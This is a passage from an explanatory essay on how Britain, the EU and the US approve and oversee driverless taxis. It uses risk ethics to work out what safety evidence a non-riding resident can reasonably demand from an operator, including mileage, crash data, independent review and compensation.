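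Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. In June, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

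The United Nations (2026) issued the official notice for Regulation 185, which covers type approval, on 30 July. This began a six-month period in which members can object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will take effect when the period ends, around 30 January 2027. The delay is normal, since GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives an expected date of 20 October 2026 for new regulations that the forum adopted in March.

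The June vote established the Global Technical Regulation without this waiting period, but it changed no national law. Authorities may also have to start work on Regulation 185 before they have agreed on guidance for interpreting it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum will not vote on that guidance until March 2027.

### Who checks the case

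The taxi company would face a different set of checks in each of three places:

| | Before the cars enter service | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise the vehicle | The government monitors authorised vehicles and reports on them every year |
| European Union | A national authority assesses the vehicle and the manufacturer's safety management | The manufacturer reports on the vehicles in service, and authorities can restrict or withdraw approval |
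| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, and some states require a permit to operate it | NHTSA investigates possible defects and can order recalls |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a named company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. A service with no driver also needs a licensed operator. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and senior managers can be liable too. These disclosure rules matter in light of the Nimrod Review, because an authority can assess only the hazards it knows about. The system is not yet in operation because the Statement of Safety Principles, which applies the "careful and competent" standard, is still a draft.

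The government must also assess each year how authorised vehicles as a whole perform against those principles. This could reveal a problem that no single approval would show, such as a rise in pedestrian injuries across several companies' fleets. But if officials looked only at national totals, they could miss a small operator with a poor record. Suppose an operator ran 500 of the country's 50,000 driverless cars, and its cars crashed five times as often per mile as the rest. If every car drove the same distance, the operator's poor record would raise the national crash rate by only 4 per cent.

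In the European Union, the manufacturer applies to one member state's authority for approval, which the other states generally recognise. The authority often relies on a technical service, a designated testing organisation that the manufacturer pays. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 revealed that the company's diesel cars had passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced pollution during them. The EU has since given the European Commission power to check vehicles itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

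American manufacturers don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and seat belts. No federal standard tests how well an automated system drives, so a company that puts new driving software in a conventional car can meet the standards without showing NHTSA a safety case. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it required Cruise to have a permit.

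The federal standards are harder to meet for cars without a steering wheel or pedals, because many of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA has studied how 81 of them could apply to new vehicle designs. Until NHTSA changes the standards, a manufacturer whose car doesn't comply has to make a case to the agency in advance for an exemption. The usual commercial exemption allows at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

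Zoox's case shows how the two routes can conflict. The company certified its own robotaxi in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next year into whether the certification was valid. In August 2025 the agency closed that investigation and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. Zoox's exemption was at issue again in 2026, along with NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. With an exemption, the agency can set conditions before the cars enter service, but an investigation may begin when they are already on the road.

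Congress may change this system through the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, which would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. Its supporters want a clearer federal framework to replace differing state rules. In June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still expected companies to have chances to influence the legislation. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, though the text may influence American regulators and manufacturers.

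NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance in the meantime. On 31 July 2026 it began collecting comments on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance, emergency crews and behaviour after a crash. The comment period is due to run until 31 July 2027, so the final guidance is unlikely to appear before then. Covington also reports that the agency has asked which existing standards no longer serve a useful safety purpose.

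The federal government doesn't check how well autonomous vehicles drive before they are deployed, so NHTSA depends heavily on crash reports. It has asked to renew its reporting programme for three years with fewer requirements, which it says would reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. Unless the renewed programme requires companies to report mileage, NHTSA still won't be able to compare operators' crash rates from its own data.

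## What evidence can affected people reasonably demand?

In Britain, the European Union and the United States, most of the evidence about a driverless taxi goes to officials or stays with the company. Suppose Ruth lives beside a tram stop in the new city and uses a wheelchair that the taxis can't carry. She will never ride in one, but she will cross the road in front of them every day. The evidence she can reasonably ask to see depends on what justifies exposing her to them.

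*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) starts by sorting people into three roles: those who face a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can have several roles. A passenger faces the risk, benefits from the ride and decides whether to get in. The company's directors benefit and decide. Ruth only faces the risk, so she has an especially strong claim to an explanation.

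### What justifies a risk that someone did not choose?

One answer is evidence that the total benefit outweighs the total harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tests this answer with the example of a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so by this rule the manager must send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person. If only totals mattered, the taxi company would owe the public only city-wide figures, and Ruth would learn nothing about her own risk.

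A second answer is consent. Passengers can consent if they know the risk and can choose another way to travel. But if everyone near a road had to agree, any resident could stop all the traffic, including Ruth's bus. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree on the same rules.

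The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a third answer, called contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks any set of general principles "that no one could reasonably reject". In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explains that people may object only on their own behalf. Ten million people who each want to avoid a slight discomfort can't add their complaints together to outweigh one person's death.

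Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after it causes harm. In a standard example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live there and that falling aircraft parts will injure one in a million of them over their lifetimes. Beforehand, each person faces a tiny risk, which seems a weak reason to ban flying. But about ten of them will suffer severe injuries, and each of those ten has a stronger complaint than any passenger who would have lost a flight under a ban.

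Scanlon originally judged risks by the harm they would eventually cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now judge them beforehand or combine the two views. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the dilemma behind this change. Most public policies become hard to justify if people can object to actual outcomes, but contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis if they can object only to expected ones.

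Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Yet most people would let a driver brake for a pedestrian in front of the ambulance, even if the delay would kill five patients. These judgments show the appeal of a combined view such as Suikkanen's in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, which counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

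If the company judges only the risks beforehand, it owes Ruth evidence of how likely its taxis are to hurt someone in her position. If it also considers the outcome, it must show what would happen to her after a crash. Endörfer argues that judging risks beforehand can't by itself justify full compensation. Suppose an injury would justify £1 million and each person has a one in a million chance of suffering it. Compensation discounted by that chance is £1 per person, which is of little use to the person who loses an arm.

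Contractualists also have a reason for disclosure that doesn't depend on reducing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes officials who could remove hazardous waste secretly or warn the public first. More people would get hurt with a warning, because some would ignore it. Contractualists still favour the warning, partly because people have reason to object when officials hide important information on the grounds that the public can't handle it.

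Hansson bases his own answer on a right not to be put at risk by others. Society may override that right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ruth, for example, accepts a small risk from other people's cars and benefits from the ambulances and deliveries that use the same roads. The system must also give her a fair share of the advantages, since otherwise it could put nearly all the danger on one group and leave that group only slightly better off.

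This is the most useful of the four answers for Ruth, because it requires the company to justify exposing her in particular. The company would have to show who faces the risk, who benefits and what it could do about any imbalance, such as buying taxis that carry wheelchairs. But Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't define a fair share, so the company and Ruth could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the arrangement is fair.

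### Are people on the street test subjects?

Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, medical researchers have generally needed consent from the people they experiment on. Participants can leave at any time, and an independent committee reviews the plan. Critics of public-road trials ask why a car company should have more freedom than a medical researcher. Uber was still developing its software when its car killed a woman in Tempe who had never agreed to take part in the trial.

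A company's service most resembles an experiment when the company drives on public roads to learn. The resemblance is stronger the more the company says it needs those roads to improve its cars. Kalra and Groves's argument for early deployment relies on this kind of learning.

The usual rules of consent don't work on a public street, because one resident's refusal would block the test for everyone. A patient can refuse a drug without affecting other patients. Ordinary traffic, including learner drivers, also puts people at risk without their consent. But a learner has an instructor, and other drivers don't repeat the learner's mistakes, whereas 500 autonomous taxis can all have the same fault.

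A closer parallel is the American research rules that let doctors, in narrow circumstances, test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. The researchers must consult the community and publish their plans and the expected risks before the trial, have an independent committee monitor the data during it, and publish the results afterwards. A taxi company could do all of this. But the rules also require that the treatment could directly benefit the patients in the trial. Ruth isn't a passenger, so she would benefit only if the taxis turned out to be safer than the cars they replaced.

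### What different groups want

Developers mostly want to give their evidence to regulators in one internationally agreed form. Some industry bodies wanted companies' data combined and anonymised, according to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, which doesn't name respondents. They said figures from cars working in different conditions could mislead people. Several opposed reporting near misses, which they considered neither useful nor practical for judging a driving system. Others pointed out that near-miss figures for human drivers usually don't exist.

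Regulators want enough evidence to make decisions without imposing separate national requirements. The Department for Transport argues that shared international rules lower costs and help safety technology spread. Its draft principles omit explainability, the ability to say why a vehicle acted as it did, because the department thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better. Some respondents disagreed, arguing that people need explanations before they can trust the vehicles.

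The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a good average safety record can't excuse negligent driving or a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. He and the law professor William Widen have proposed that courts hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one. An injured person could then show that a self-driving taxi drove carelessly without finding the fault in its software.

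Road-user groups want safety to improve for each of the following: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders. Many respondents to the British call for evidence wanted companies to report near misses, because these can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Some feared that companies would fail to record minor incidents or deliberately leave them out.

No disability group responded, but other respondents raised concerns on disabled people's behalf. They said that testers don't use dummies with a wide enough range of appearances and movements, and they wanted disabled people involved from the start. In the United States, the National Federation of the Blind has supported driverless cars because they could let blind people travel independently, provided that blind people can use the controls. Disabled people may therefore want both faster access to the taxis and stronger evidence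 that the taxis will detect them.

Emergency services care about delays and obstruction as well as crashes. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief opposed an expansion of driverless taxi services, citing dozens of cases in which the cars had interfered with her crews. She needed evidence about blocked roads, delays and how quickly a company answered the phone. Safety researchers often overlook such matters. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects on autonomous technology and found that only one had used a method for studying the wider working environment.

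### Nine demands, tested

A demand is reasonable if the company can meet it, it bears on the person's own risk or ability to respond to that risk, and meeting it doesn't burden other people too much.

**The operational design domain (ODD) and the safety standard.** The company already has to set the limits of its ODD, so publishing them takes little extra work. Ruth could then check whether her tram stop falls within them. In the Department for Transport's workshops, rural drivers and urban non-drivers wanted this information before deployment, to see whether the vehicles could handle local roads. The company should also say which safety standard it used and how it measured the vehicles' performance against it. Ruth can't learn much from "as safe as a careful driver" unless she knows which drivers, roads and kinds of harm the company compared.

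**Test coverage and known gaps.** A company can list the gaps it knows about, even though it can't list every gap. "We have not tested braking on wet tram rails" is more useful to Ruth than "we tested 50,000 bus passes". Some details, such as a pattern that makes a pedestrian invisible to the cameras, could help someone attack the taxis. The company can give those details to the authority immediately and publish them after the repair. It shouldn't use that exception to hide ordinary gaps, such as a lack of testing on rails or in snow.

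Ruth can reasonably demand an **independent review**, because she can't check the software herself and the company's experts may be wrong. Hansson notes that for people outside a field, the possibility that experts are mistaken can be the largest part of a risk. Suppose the company puts her yearly chance of dying in a collision with one of its taxis at 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, her overall risk is about 1 in 900,000, eleven times the company's estimate. A good reviewer makes that kind of error less likely.

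An independent review costs money and may delay the service, but it lets someone outside the company examine confidential material. Workshop participants trusted independent certification or audits more than any other evidence. A certificate alone would not have revealed the poor checking in the Nimrod case, so the public should also be able to see who did the review, who paid for it, what the reviewers couldn't examine and what the company changed as a result.

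People can reasonably ask the company to publish mileage alongside crash counts, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without it. The company already records mileage, so publishing it would take little extra work. The figures need to separate miles driven with and without a safety driver, and give the type of road and the weather. Competitors might use detailed mileage to work out where demand is highest, but the company could publish totals for each district a few months late, and Ruth could still calculate a crash rate from those.

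**Results by group and place.** A city-wide average could hide a danger to wheelchair users, but crash figures alone would take years to reveal it. The fleet of 500 taxis drives about 34 million miles a year. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes with pedestrians over that distance. If 1 per cent of those crashes involved wheelchair users, there would be one about every eight years.

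A harm can also be real but too small for statistics to detect. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the lung cancer rate from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent among 1,000 people. It causes five extra cases, but no study of those people could distinguish them from chance. Ruth should therefore ask for test results as well as crash counts. The company can test whether its taxis detect wheelchairs of different heights, in rain and when coming out from behind a bus, and publish how often they miss one. When it reports real crashes, it should leave out details that could identify the injured person.

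Affected people can reasonably demand prompt disclosure of incidents. After a serious crash, the company can publish the time, place, injuries and basic sequence of events within days, then add the cause later. Early accounts may be wrong or seem to blame the taxi unfairly, so the company should state what investigators don't yet know. Near misses need different treatment because a company with better sensors may record more of them, and a public ranking could penalize careful monitoring. The authority should see the individual records, and the public should see the main trends and any danger that people can avoid.

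Many respondents to the British call for evidence wanted investigations that look for causes instead of assigning blame. Aviation investigators publish their findings but protect some witness statements and cockpit recordings, so that people will speak openly. Road investigators could do the same without hiding what the vehicle did.

**Conditions for suspension.** The company and the authority should agree before launch on what would stop the service, while neither has a crash to explain. Some events, such as a taxi dragging someone or failing to recognise a wheelchair, should stop part of the service immediately. Hansson argues that officials shouldn't ignore early signs of danger just because the evidence falls short of scientific proof.

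A rule based on crash counts has to balance false alarms against missed problems. If the taxis match Waymo's record, the fleet will have about two injury crashes a month. A rule that suspends the service after seven in one month would stop such a fleet about once in 25 years. If the crash rate rose to the human benchmark, the rule would suspend the service in about 90 per cent of months, but if the rate only doubled, it would do so in about 9 per cent. A lower threshold would often stop a safe service and leave passengers stranded, so the authority also needs to watch longer trends.

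**Compensation.** Ruth should know before the service starts who would pay if a taxi injured her, and how she would claim. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would allow activities such as flying only if operators take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Insurance can make this affordable. At Waymo's rate, the fleet would have about 23 injury crashes a year. If the average payment per crash were £100,000, an invented figure, the total would be £2.3 million, or about 60p for each of the fleet's 3.65 million trips.

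Compensation moves some of the cost from Ruth to the people who benefit from the taxis and gives the company a financial reason to prevent crashes, though it doesn't prevent the injury and can't restore a life. The company shouldn't require her to keep the facts secret in return for payment, because other residents may face the same danger.

### Why nobody can demand proof of zero risk

No company can prove that its taxis will never hurt anyone. By the zero-failure formula, even a billion miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the death rate is below about 0.3 per 100 million miles.

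Demanding certainty would also harm other people. At 34 million miles a year, the fleet would need eight years to drive even the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If it had to wait for certainty, it would never start service, and residents would continue to face the risks of human driving. The same standard would also rule out buses, ambulances and bicycles.

The Department for Transport says it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions, but participants in its workshops often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents they discussed. A company that calls its self-driving taxis "safe" without describing the remaining risk also encourages people to expect no collisions. The people affected can't reasonably demand zero risk, but they can demand an estimate of the risk, its uncertainty, and an explanation of why the company can't reasonably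 reduce the risk further.

### Trade secrets and delay

Companies have good reason to keep their source code, sensor designs and training data secret, because competitors could copy work that cost hundreds of millions of pounds to develop. If companies had to publish all of it, they might invest less in making cars safer. Ruth would gain little from the source code anyway, because she couldn't use it to work out her risk.

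The argument for secrecy is much weaker for crashes, mileage, operating limits and test failures. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data and is still the leading American operator. But in 2022 it went to court to stop California's Department of Motor Vehicles from releasing parts of its permit application, including information about how it handled emergencies and collisions. A judge issued a preliminary order keeping the disputed parts confidential.

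Officials can reduce conflicts over redactions by making companies justify each one separately. If the description of a crash with a cyclist includes a sentence about a secret sensor, the company can remove that sentence and leave in the speed, the weather and what happened to the cyclist. An independent reviewer should see the full version, because the public has to rely more on the reviewer when more is redacted.

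Delay can also lead to more injury crashes, depending on how safe the taxis are. The fleet would drive about 2.8 million miles a month. If it were as safe as Waymo's and replaced only human driving, each month of delay would lead to about nine more injury crashes. If the taxis crashed twice as often as human drivers, opening a month early would cause about ten more. A company can't use the first figure to justify skipping the tests that would show which case applies.

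Most of the nine demands take little extra time to meet, because the company should already have the information. Publishing a summary of its safety case might take days. New tests on tram rails might take weeks, but the company could start service on other streets in the meantime.

### What people can obtain today

Residents' access to evidence depends heavily on where they live:

| | California | US federal government | Britain |
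|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The state publishes where permitted services may run | Companies need not publish them | The public system is not yet in place |
| Crashes | The state publishes companies' collision reports | NHTSA publishes reports, some with redactions | The government will have to report on the vehicles each year |
| Mileage | The state publishes figures for permitted testing and passenger services | NHTSA's crash order doesn't require them | The government is still deciding what to measure |
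| Full safety case | The public has no general right to see it | The public has no general right to see it | The public has no general right to see it |
| Compensation | Companies must show that they can pay $5 million in claims | It depends mainly on state law | The vehicle's insurer pays first |

California comes closest to meeting the demands because companies need state permits, and two state agencies publish some of the information they collect. But the companies write the collision reports themselves and can ask the agencies to keep parts of their other submissions confidential. A resident also has to combine several sources to compare crashes with mileage.

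Anyone can download federal crash reports from NHTSA and read its recall filings. But the agency has let companies claim confidentiality for the description of a crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). Without these details, a resident may learn that a taxi hit a cyclist but not how it happened, whether the same software is still in use or whether the car should have been driving there. Withholding them may protect a business secret, but they would help other cyclists judge their risk.

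Britain has a clearer rule on compensation than the United States. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the people injured, then can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Injured people don't have to prove a software fault to be paid. In the United States, an injured person may have to sue a company that holds most of the evidence.

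Access to safety evidence is less certain in Britain, where the Department for Transport hasn't yet settled which figures companies will report or the public will see. It expects the wider regulatory system to be ready in the second half of 2027. An annual report could help Ruth if it breaks down the figures by operator, place and group of road users. But it could reach her months after a new danger appeared, so she would also need incident reports during the year.

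### What Ruth could ask the taxi company

Before the taxis arrive, the company could answer the nine demands on two pages, with links to the detailed evidence. The answers below are invented:

| Demand | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| ODD | The taxis don't drive in heavy rain, and slow to 27 km/h beside stopped buses |
| Safety standard | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, with no increase in injuries to pedestrians or wheelchair users |
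| Coverage and gaps | 50,000 simulated bus passes and 40 track tests on wet asphalt, but no tests on wet tram rails |
| Independent review | The reviewer's name, fee, findings and limits, and the changes the company made |
| Mileage and crashes | Monthly figures for each district, with and without safety drivers |
| Groups and places | Detection results for wheelchairs, and injury counts by type of road user |
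| Incidents | Basic facts within three days of a serious crash, and the cause when investigators know it |
| Suspension | The taxis leave tram streets if one reading shows less grip than the safety case assumes |
| Compensation | The insurer's name and a telephone number for claims |

The company should also provide the answers in large print, in plain language and by telephone. Workshop participants wanted information in several forms, including ones for people who don't use the internet. Some said they probably wouldn't read all the data but would trust the service more if they could.

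Ruth would see at once that the company hasn't tested braking on wet tram rails, although taxis will cross the rails outside her home. The speed limit of 27 km/h beside buses relies on a calculation about those rails rather than a test. She can reasonably ask the company to keep its taxis off tram streets until it has done the tests and an independent reviewer has checked them. The company would lose some journeys and some passengers would have to walk further, but the rest of the service could open on time.

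Ruth can't reasonably ask the company to drive 275 million miles first, publish its source code, or keep its taxis from ever passing her home just because she will never ride in one. But the company could strengthen its case by adding taxis that carry wheelchairs, so that she gets some of the benefit as well as the risk. If the authority allows taxis onto her street before the rail tests, it should tell her why.
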